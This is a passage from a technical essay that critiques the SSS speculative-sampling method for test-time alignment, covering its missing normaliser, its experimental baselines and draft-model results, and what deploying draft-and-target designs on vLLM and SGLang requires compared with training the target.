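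When Z_t is above 1, the system rejects too few tokens, and the rewarded token's probability can still end up too low. With a vocabulary of two tokens, one of which is rewarded, SSS's output distribution always lies between the target model's distribution and the optimum, whichever way the models differ.

The proof also treats one token at a time and leaves out the preceding text. This is harmless for standard speculative sampling, but the tilted distribution's next-token probabilities depend on the value function, which the SSS formulas don't contain. The earlier two-token example shows the combined effect. The target reached a rewarded ending with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, while the reference draft reached one with probability 0.5 after either token.

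| Method | Rewarded ending after A | Rewarded ending after B | Chance of starting with A | Overall chance of a rewarded ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SSS | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Tilted optimum | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Z_t is 1.40 after A and 0.60 after B, the two sums that emulated fine-tuning discards when it rescales. Emulated fine-tuning gets the endings right but the first token wrong, and SSS gets both wrong. If Z_t were 1 after every unfinished answer, both errors would disappear and Theorem 1 would also hold for complete answers.

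Image generators that work with continuous noise avoid part of this problem. Xie and colleagues combine their models through gradients of the log-probability. The normalising constant has a gradient of zero, so they can add the small pair's contribution to the large model's without computing a normalising sum. A language model samples from a discrete vocabulary, so its probabilities require that sum.

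### Restoring the normaliser

The correction divides the ratio by Z_t wherever it appears. The acceptance probability becomes min(1, π_target/(Z_t · π_reference)), and the replacement is drawn from the positive part of π_aligned · (π_target/(Z_t · π_reference) − 1). In the example with red, green and blue, green is now accepted 39% of the time instead of 33%, and the output probabilities are 0.545, 0.182 and 0.273, which match the optimum.

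The correction adds almost no computation. By the time the system checks a token, the three models have already computed their full next-token distributions at that position. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so calculating Z_t takes fewer than half a million operations, compared with about 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter target model to process one token.

The corrected method is standard speculative sampling with the aligned draft as the draft and a new distribution as the target, namely

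π_target · π_aligned/π_reference, divided by its sum Z_t

This is the next-token rule of emulated fine-tuning, for which Mitchell and colleagues published a speculative version in 2023.

Mitchell and colleagues draw a token from the combined distribution with a fixed random seed and keep the draft's token if the two match. A corrected SSS would instead use an accept-or-replace rule, which keeps the draft's token with probability Σ min(p, q), where p and q are the two distributions. Two random draws from p and q can't agree more often than this, however they are linked, so a corrected SSS should accept at least as many tokens as the 2023 method from the same three models. That would be a useful gain in speed, but it wouldn't change what the system generates.

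### The claim to be first

Li and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, SSS is the first method to perform test-time alignment with only a draft model and a target model. If the claim means alignment by drafting without an external reward model, Mitchell and colleagues did this two years earlier with emulated fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues don't cite.

Read literally, the claim excludes SSS itself, which needs the reference draft. Other methods do use just two models. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the SSS preprint, fine-tunes TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat for safety and uses it both to steer Llama2-13b-chat and to draft for it. An initial version combined the two models' probabilities with a fixed weight, but a low weight on the small model gave too little safety and a high one made the answers much less useful. The final method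 therefore switches between ways of combining them as it generates the answer.

SSS makes a narrower contribution. It puts the small pair's preference directly into an accept-or-replace rule, and its experiments use draft models of 125 to 500 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the small models in Mitchell and colleagues' speculative decoding experiments.

### Reward and speed on HH-RLHF

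The experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF and generated answers of up to 128 tokens on one Nvidia L40S GPU with 48 GB of memory. Besides the two OPT pairs, Li and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with Qwama-0.5B, a small Qwen model converted to Llama-3's vocabulary so that it could draft for Llama models. The baselines were best-of-N, TreeBoN and CARDS, an earlier method by Li, Wang and colleagues that shares two authors with SSS.

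The team measured quality by gold reward, the score from a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model that was not used in generation. This is fairer than tests in which the reward model that guided generation also scored the outputs, but it still measures agreement with only one model. The team used no human raters.

With the Llama-3 pair, SSS was 5.4 times as fast as best-of-10, but its gold reward was slightly lower, at 6.14 compared with 6.37. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.23 higher than another has a 56% chance of being preferred. This result is an exception to Li and colleagues' claim that SSS consistently outperforms existing test-time alignment methods in both quality and efficiency.

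The saving depends on how best-of-10 ran. In all three pairs, SSS took longer than the target took to write one answer alone, so best-of-10 with Llama-3 must have taken more than 5.4 times as long as a single answer. The target can write ten answers in a batch in about the time it needs for one, as estimated earlier, and the KV caches for ten answers of this length take less than half a gigabyte. The measured time therefore suggests that the system generated the answers largely one after another. For a single user, a batched best-of-10 would probably have been about as fast as SSS, and perhaps faster.

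The number of target calls also depends on whether the system batches the answers. Ten answers of 128 tokens require 1,280 target passes if the system writes them separately and 128 if it batches them. SSS needs at most 128 passes because every round adds at least one token, and fewer if the target accepts more. A busy server with no spare computing capacity would benefit from SSS's smaller workload even if a single user saw no difference.

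SSS was slower than the target alone, although drafting is supposed to speed the target up. One reason may be that acceptance rates were low for speculative sampling. Even before alignment, the target accepted only 33% or 42% of the OPT drafts' tokens. The small models also take longer per pass than their size implies, because software spends a roughly fixed time on each layer. OPT-13B has 37 times as many weights as OPT-350M, but it has 40 layers to the smaller model's 24. SSS also has to run the reference draft. The experiments used the general-purpose Transformers library, and a serving engine built for speed might give a different result.

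The reward models that guided the baselines were about as small as the draft models. This makes sense for comparing what each method achieves when a small model learns the preference, and it made the baselines faster than larger reward models would have. But it probably lowered their rewards, since small reward models tend to rank answers less accurately. The papers that introduced these kinds of method mostly used reward models with 7 billion parameters or more. The public code for both methods, lblaoke's *Efficient Test-Time Alignment for LLMs*, pairs a 7-billion-parameter target with a reward model of the same size in its example. A comparison with a 125-million-parameter reward model is of little use to a company that can already run one that large.

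### What the drafts had learned

SSS transfers to the target whatever DPO changed in the small model. The paper's scores for these small models cast doubt on the explanation that SSS works by passing on a learned preference. The first three columns of numbers give the gold reward of each small model's own answers.

| Small model | Before fine-tuning | After SFT (reference draft) | After DPO (aligned draft) | Implicit reward accuracy after DPO |
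|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwama-0.5B | 4.29 | 3.49 | 3.75 | 43% |
| OPT-125M | 3.46 | 3.55 | 3.18 | 54% |
| OPT-350M | 3.35 | 3.59 | 3.45 | 62% |

None of the draft models had its highest gold reward after DPO. DPO lowered the gold reward of both OPT models, and although it raised Qwama's, the result was still lower than before any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DPO consistently gives the best trade-off. For OPT-125M, it gave the worst result of the three on both gold reward and implicit reward accuracy.

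Implicit reward accuracy is presumably the share of answer pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the answer that people preferred. Guessing would give 50%, so Qwama's 43% would mean that its reward ranked most pairs wrongly. However, the paper also reports an accuracy for the models before fine-tuning, which have no earlier version to form a ratio with, so the calculation may use plain likelihoods instead.

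The implicit reward is useful only if DPO raises the likelihood of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In the same results, DPO raised OPT-125M's average likelihood from 0.354 to 0.394 for preferred answers and from 0.355 to 0.400 for rejected ones, so the rejected answers gained slightly more. For OPT-350M, both averages fell, but the average for rejected answers fell further. For Qwama, the preferred answers gained slightly more. DPO could still have improved the ranking within individual pairs, but these averages give no evidence that OPT-125M had learned the preference.

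Zhou and colleagues showed that a small model can evaluate text well even if it generates poor text. A lower gold reward for the draft's own text therefore doesn't prove that its log-ratio is useless, but it leaves the source of any improvement in the target unclear. Running SSS with a draft trained by DPO on randomly swapped labels could have settled this. If the gold reward rose just as much, the preference labels would not be the cause.

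### A baseline that should have matched

Standard speculative sampling, also included as a baseline, should give the same gold reward as the target alone, apart from chance, because it samples from the same distribution. In the results, the two differ. The draft's training can't explain this in a correct implementation, because the exact acceptance rule prevents the draft from changing the output distribution. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) points out that earlier work on safety and speculative decoding had not tested whether a draft's alignment affects the checked output.

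The likely explanations are a coding error, different sampling settings for the two methods, or random variation, any of which could also affect the SSS result. The difference between these two rows, which should agree, roughly indicates how much the gold reward can change for reasons unrelated to alignment.

Random variation is hard to judge because each result comes from a single run. In the conference's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the team answered no when asked whether they reported error bars, citing their computational budget, and no when asked about the number of examples and the data splits. An example command in the public code tests 300 prompts. If the experiments used that many and individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 0.16. The gap of 0.23 between SSS and best-of-10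 would then be well within the range of chance, as would many gaps in favour of SSS.

### An exponent that departs from the theorem

Li and colleagues found that SSS earned a higher gold reward when they changed the replacement formula to

π_aligned^γ · (π_target/π_reference − 1), keeping the positive part and rescaling

The theorem corresponds to γ = 1, but the best value for the pair of OPT-13B and OPT-350M was below 0.5. The paper presents adjusting γ as a practical way to cope with draft models imperfectly trained with DPO.

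An exponent γ below 1 flattens the aligned draft's distribution, so the draft has less influence on which token replaces a rejected one. At γ = 0 it has no influence, and the system chooses replacements only by how much more likely they are under the target than under the reference draft. In the example with red, green and blue, γ = 0.5 changes the output probabilities to 0.504, 0.154 and 0.342. The total variation distance from the tilted optimum doubles from 0.035 to 0.070. Most of the excess probability goes to blue, which earns no reward and was the least likely token under the reference draft.

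Lower values of γ worked better, which fits the evidence that the drafts had learned little. If the aligned draft carried a reliable preference, reducing its influence on the replacements should have lowered the gold reward. The result could also mean that small drafts are overconfident for reasons unrelated to reward. Either way, the version of SSS that performed best is not the one the theorem describes, and an engineer has to tune γ using a gold reward model. SSS therefore still needs a reward model during development, although not while it answers users.

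### The comparison with fully trained models

Li and colleagues tested whether SSS approaches the optimum of the RLHF objective by comparing it with two preference-trained Llama-3-8B models.

| Method | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| DPO | 4.85 |
| PPO | 5.62 |
| SSS | 6.14 |

The SSS paper argues that the trained models earned lower rewards because they only approximate the optimum. But other developers trained and publicly released both models, and may have used different data, a different reward and a different β, so the models don't show what RLHF would have achieved in the SSS experiment. GenARM's comparison with DPO was better controlled in this respect, and the two methods performed about equally.

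A higher reward also doesn't show that a method is closer to the optimum, because the objective subtracts a penalty for departing from the target model. A method could earn a higher gold reward than both trained models and still be further from π* than either of them.

The team could have tested the theorem more directly by recording Z_t, which can be calculated from the three models alone. If Z_t stayed close to 1 throughout the generated answers, the missing normaliser would hardly matter for these pairs. Values far from 1 would show where SSS departs from emulated fine-tuning and by how much.

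### Stated limitations and later work

Li and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its assumption that the draft model is well aligned. Whether the draft is well aligned depends on how the developer trains it, and this is hard to check because nobody knows the true reward function. They say that performance therefore depends on tuning the hyperparameters of that training. They also expect that a draft aligned for one task may do poorly on others, since a small model may not generalise well. The experiments don't test this, because HH-RLHF supplied both the training preferences and the evaluation prompts. They don't list the missing normaliser as a limitation, but it would remain a problem even with a perfectly aligned draft.

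As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication or direct extension of SSS. The baselines for *LLMdoctor* (2026), a test-time alignment method evaluated on HH-RLHF, include ARGS, CARDS, Transfer-Q and GenARM. Xie and colleagues list emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, but not SSS, among earlier weak-to-strong methods.

The public code should make replication easier, since it contains functions for both CARDS and SSS. Its usage example specifies a target and a reward model but no draft checkpoints, so anyone repeating the work has to find out which reference and aligned drafts to use. Running the published rule and the corrected one on the same three checkpoints would be especially useful, because any difference in gold reward could then come only from the normaliser or chance.

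## What draft-and-target methods still require

A team that deploys SSS no longer loads a reward model, but it still needs preference data, a training run, three checkpoints that share a vocabulary, and a serving engine whose acceptance rule it can change. Emulated fine-tuning uses the same three models, so most of these requirements apply to it too.

### Preference data and training

The aligned draft learns from the same pairs of answers as a reward model would, so it needs as much labelling, but its training run is smaller. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and DPO adds two more for the reference model. If a team has 100,000 pairs and each answer with its prompt is 500 tokens long, the data comes to 100 million tokens. The table gives the time for one pass over this data on the example chip at its full 300 trillion operations per second, though actual training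 is much slower.

| Model that the team trains | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Draft with 0.5 billion weights, DPO | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 22 minutes |
| Reward model with 8 billion weights | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4 hours |
| Target with 8 billion weights, DPO | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.9 hours |
| Target with 70 billion weights, DPO | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 52 hours |

If annotators spend a minute on each pair, labelling takes about 1,670 hours. Training a small draft instead of an 8-billion-weight target saves little by comparison. The saving matters more for a 70-billion-weight target, which also needs many chips at once to hold the training state.

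A new preference requires a new aligned draft, although the target and the reference draft can stay the same. A draft with 0.5 billion weights takes up 1 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, so a server can hold several. Each one needs its own preference data and must be tested with the target, because Gan and colleagues found that some small guides made their targets worse. SSS fixes the strength of the preference during training, through β, whereas emulated fine-tuning lets a developer adjust it while the system is running by raising the ratio π_aligned/π_reference to a power.

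### One vocabulary for three models

Speculative sampling compares the probabilities that two models give to the same token, so both models need that token in their vocabularies. The two draft models share a vocabulary because one is a copy of the other, but the target must share it too, and many model families have no small model suitable for drafting. *TokenTiming* (Xiao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the smaller of which has 20 billion parameters and is too large to speed up the 120-billion-parameter model much.

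TokenTiming lets a draft with a different vocabulary propose text:

1. The draft writes several tokens, and the system turns them into plain text.
2. The target's tokeniser splits that text into the target's own tokens.
3. An alignment algorithm matches the two sequences by spelling. If the draft wrote "Scal" and "ing" where the target has the single token "Scaling", both draft tokens map to it.
4. The system transfers the draft's probabilities along these matches, and the target accepts or rejects its own tokens as usual.

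Xiao and colleagues tested TokenTiming on 25 pairs of models. The speed-ups ranged from 1.02× to 1.57×, and the best came from two Qwen3 models that shared a vocabulary. Among pairs with clearly different vocabularies, the best speed-up was 1.54×, from Phi-4 with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 draft. An earlier method, token-level intersection (TLI), drops the draft's tokens that the target lacks and rescales the probabilities of the rest. TokenTiming was faster than TLI in 22 pairs, equal in one and slower in two.

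The paper describes TokenTiming as lossless, which is doubtful. The acceptance rule is exact only if it uses the true probability that the draft would propose each target token, which is the sum of the probabilities of every draft sequence with the same spelling. The transferred probability only approximates this sum. The published algorithm also draws the token after a rejection from the target's full distribution, although the paper's background section gives the correct replacement rule. In the earlier example, the same shortcut raised the probability of "coffee" from 0.30 to 0.39.

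Small errors of this kind may be tolerable when the draft only adds speed. In SSS, however, the draft's probabilities encode the preference, so a faulty transfer would distort the alignment. The byte-level conversion described earlier fits better because it can steer a target with small models from another family.

### When the target changes

Companies replace and fine-tune their models often, and a draft model trained for the old version may slow the new one down. *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* measures this with a draft made for Qwen2.5-7B. When the same draft was used with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, generation ran at 0.84 times the speed of the target alone, and at 0.69 times with random sampling.

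The paper's remedy, EDA, splits part of the draft model into a shared component, which stays fixed, and a private one, which is trained to match the new target. The new target generates the training answers, and EDA keeps the half that differs most from general text. Adaptation took 2.0 hours, compared with 5.1 for retraining, and updated 27.5% as many parameters. The speed-up on mathematics rose to 3.27, or 2.06 with random sampling. Full fine-tuning on the same selected answers gave almost the same acceptance as EDA on GSM8K, so the split reduces the training needed, while using the target's own answers accounts for most of the gain in speed.

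EDA trains a draft to imitate its target, so applying it to an aligned draft could erase the preference that the draft has learned. A team using SSS would have to adapt the reference draft first and then repeat the preference training on a copy of it. The team may be able to skip the adaptation, but it would still need to retest the target and both drafts together, because the SSS error depends on how the target and the reference draft differ.

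Tools for training draft models have improved. vLLM (2025) described training them as difficult and time-consuming when it released its own library for the task, and LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* (2026) supports six families of draft models. These tools speed up decoding by training the draft to match the target's internal states or outputs, and preference training must still be done separately.

### What vLLM and SGLang support

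Both major open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, can run a separate draft model. vLLM's *Draft Models*, in the stable documentation of 24 November 2026, shows how to load one, and vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* links that documentation to version 0.33.0. SGLang version 0.5.23 came out on 30 October 2026 (SGLang, 2026), and SGLang's *speculative decoding*, as of 13 November, describes a STANDALONE mode for a small draft model.

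vLLM's support is recent. The engine lost this feature in a redesign, and a forum answer under *Standalone draft model is removed in v0.x releases (x>10)* blames the difficulty of managing KV caches for more than one model. An outside contributor restored it in January 2026. By default, vLLM requires a shared vocabulary. It offers TLI for other pairs, but only if the draft always proposes its most probable token. That is also the default for ordinary pairs. Standard speculative sampling remains exact with such proposals, whereas SSS assumes that the system draws them at random from the aligned draft.

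Neither vLLM nor SGLang documents a way to run the SSS rule. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding*, a guide from June 2026, lists strict, probabilistic and synthetic acceptance modes. In the source code of version 0.23.0, vLLM's sampler takes one draft distribution and one target distribution, and no reference draft. SGLang lets an operator set one draft model and lower two acceptance thresholds. Lower thresholds let more of the draft's tokens through, but SGLang does not divide out the reference draft's probabilities, so the small model's mistakes get through along with its preferences.

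vLLM does have an experimental option for loading a custom class that proposes tokens. Suppose this class drew tokens from the aligned draft but reported the reference draft's probabilities for them. If the sampler used those probabilities, it would accept tokens exactly as SSS does. It would still draw the wrong replacements, from the positive part of π_target − π_reference, because SSS multiplies that difference by π_aligned/π_reference.

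The corrected rule is closer to what vLLM offers, since it is standard speculative sampling with a new target distribution. vLLM's *custom logitsprocs* explains how to load a function that changes the target's logits without editing the engine. This function could add the difference between the two drafts' logits, and the built-in sampler could then apply speculative sampling as usual. The function would have to run the reference draft at every drafted position, keep that model's cache, and obtain the aligned draft's logits, perhaps by running the aligned draft a second time.

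The route is untested and may not work in every version. The speculative sampler in vLLM 0.23.0 skips custom functions that can change which token ranks first. Later documentation covers their use with drafted tokens but warns that the interface may change. One of the example functions, described in vLLM's *logits processor*, does not run with speculative decoding.

The alternative is to maintain a private version of the engine. *Up to 3.55x Faster* (Ruiz, 2026) describes restoring draft models to vLLM. Approval took 136 days, and Ruiz had to resolve conflicts with other people's changes at least ten times. Some mistakes in handling the cache or memory buffers produced garbage text without an error message. SGLang released a new version about every two weeks in autumn 2026, so a private patch to it would need frequent attention.

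### Drafting on a busy server

Ruiz also measured how the benefit of drafting changes with load, using ordinary speculative decoding and always taking the most probable token. The largest speed-up was 3.55 times, for Llama-3.3-70B with a 1-billion-parameter draft model. Drafting helped most with one to four requests at a time, and was slower than plain decoding at 128 or more.

In one of Ruiz's example runs, with 32 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-32B and four drafted tokens per round, the target accepted 71% of first drafted tokens but only 27% of fourth ones. Each round yielded 2.85 tokens on average, for which the target processed five positions, or 1.75 for each token the user received. Once arithmetic limits speed, this extra work causes delays.

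The example chip reaches that limit at 150 positions per pass, because an 8-billion-weight model needs 0.053 milliseconds of arithmetic per position and 8 milliseconds to fetch its weights. The table applies the figures from Ruiz's run to this chip and leaves out the draft's time and the KV cache.

| Requests at once | Plain decoding, time per token | Target pass with drafting | Drafting, time per token |
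|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 ms | 8 ms | 2.8 ms |
| 30 | 8 ms | 8 ms | 2.8 ms |
| 86 | 8 ms | 23 ms | 8 ms |
| 150 | 8 ms | 40 ms | 14 ms |

The break-even point of 86 requests falls within the range Ruiz's tests suggest, where drafting still gave a gain at 64 requests but a loss at 128, though the models and chips differ. vLLM's guide lists a medium gain from a draft model even under heavy load, but describes its table as qualitative. Ruiz's tests used short answers. The break-even point could move with long contexts, because reading the KV cache takes more of the time and fewer requests fit in memory.

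A lower acceptance rate lowers the break-even point. Before preference training, the better OPT pair in the SSS paper would have yielded 1.70 tokens per target pass under the standard rule, or 2.9 positions per token. At that rate, drafting would lose its advantage on the example chip at about 51 requests.

An operator running ordinary speculative decoding can switch off the draft model when the server is busy without changing the output distribution. With SSS, switching off the draft also removes the preference, so the service would have to keep drafting even though it reduces throughput, add hardware, or send users the unaligned target's answers. Emulated fine-tuning can stop drafting and keep the preference, but it must then run all three models for every token.

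### Losing the separate score

A company that removes the reward model loses the score it could log and compare with a threshold. The implicit reward can replace that score with almost no extra computation, because the system has already computed the probabilities needed to calculate it.

This score is hard to use as an alarm because it measures how much preference training changed the small model. Suppose the reference draft refuses one dangerous request with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the aligned draft refuses both with probability 0.99. If each refusal is treated as a single answer, the log-ratios are 0.10 and 2.29. A service that flagged every answer below 1 would flag the first refusal but not the second, although both are equally safe. The gap comes from the term β log Z(x), which differs between prompts. Ordinary reward scores also have an arbitrary zero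 point for each prompt, but developers can calibrate a reward model on finished answers and choose a threshold from the results.

The aligned draft's score isn't an independent check, because a draft that has learned to favor a harmful answer will both promote that answer and give it a high score. A reward model that guides generation has the same weakness, so an audit needs a different model in either case. Results may also not be exactly reproducible, because token log-probabilities can vary between runs, according to vLLM's guide.

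A company that decodes without a reward model can recover part of what it loses if it runs one later on a sample of finished answers, which doesn't make users wait. These checks can reveal that quality is falling, but they can't stop a bad answer from reaching a user.

### Training the preference into the target

A company that controls the target's weights can avoid most of these problems by training the target itself. After DPO or reinforcement learning, generation still needs only one model and one pass per token. There is little reason to expect worse answers than from guiding the frozen model, since the two approaches performed about equally well in GenARM's comparison with DPO.

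A LoRA adapter makes this option more flexible. The company can merge the adapter into the weights, which adds no computation during decoding, or keep it separate and remove it to restore the original model. Separate adapters add little computation because they have few parameters, and they let one copy of the large model serve several preferences. SGLang can select an adapter for each request.

Training can also absorb the benefit of best-of-N. Let F(y) be the share of the target's answers to a prompt that score no higher than y. When ties are rare, best-of-N returns y with a probability of about

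π_target(y|x) · N · F(y)^(N−1)

With N = 16, the highest-scoring answers become 16 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the ranking of answers matters, so the reward's zero point and scale have no effect.

*BOND*, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, trains a model to match the distribution of best-of-N answers by minimising a mixture of the forward and backward KL divergences. With Google's Gemma models, it outperformed other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks. The trained model generates one answer instead of the 16 required by best-of-16, and it needs the reward model only during training. However, training also makes any answers that the reward model overrates more likely, and correcting this requires another training run.

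A trained target also works with ordinary speculative decoding. The acceptance rule preserves the aligned distribution, and the operator can turn drafting on and off as traffic changes. The draft may need adapting to the trained target, which EDA was designed to do, and an unmodified engine can run the result.

### Four designs compared

The counts below refer to complete models in memory. "Draft and target only" means SSS or emulated fine-tuning.

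| Design | Models in memory | Training needed | Changing the preference | Fit to closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in the loop | 2: target, reward model | Reward model | Replace the reward model and refit its settings | Good for best-of-N, which needs only text; token-level methods need probabilities |
| Draft plus reward model | 3: draft, target, reward model | Reward model; an existing draft may do | Replace the reward model and refit its settings; the draft can stay | Partial: RSD needs a target that can continue a given text, and GSI needs the probabilities of that text |
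| Draft and target only | 3: target, aligned draft, reference draft | Both drafts, unless a suitable pair exists | Train a new aligned draft | Poor: needs full next-token probabilities at every drafted position |
| Trained target | 1, plus any adapters | Target or adapter; a reward model too for some methods | Train again, or switch to an adapter that already exists | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning |

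The trained target is the best choice for a company that owns the weights, has heavy traffic and expects its preference to stay the same for months. The cost of training is spread over every answer, and the cost of serving doesn't rise. Adapters make this practical for a handful of preferences, but not for a separate preference for every user.

Using a reward model at inference time suits customers of closed models, who can often only request several answers and rank them. It also suits services that must block low-scoring answers and teams whose criteria change faster than they can retrain. Swiss-Knife's exchangeable scorers help such teams but slow generation considerably.

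Using a draft model alongside the reward model makes sense when the target model is much larger than both, the work divides into steps that a scorer can check, and the server has spare arithmetic capacity. Mathematics on a lightly loaded server meets these conditions, but general conversation doesn't yet because it lacks good scorers for unfinished answers.

Using only draft models and a target model makes sense in fewer situations. The target must be too large to train but run on hardware where the team can read its full probabilities. A small model with the same vocabulary must also exist. The preference should show in wording, such as tone or refusal, and traffic should be light enough for drafting to save time. A team that meets these conditions would do better with emulated fine-tuning or the corrected acceptance rule than with SSS as published.
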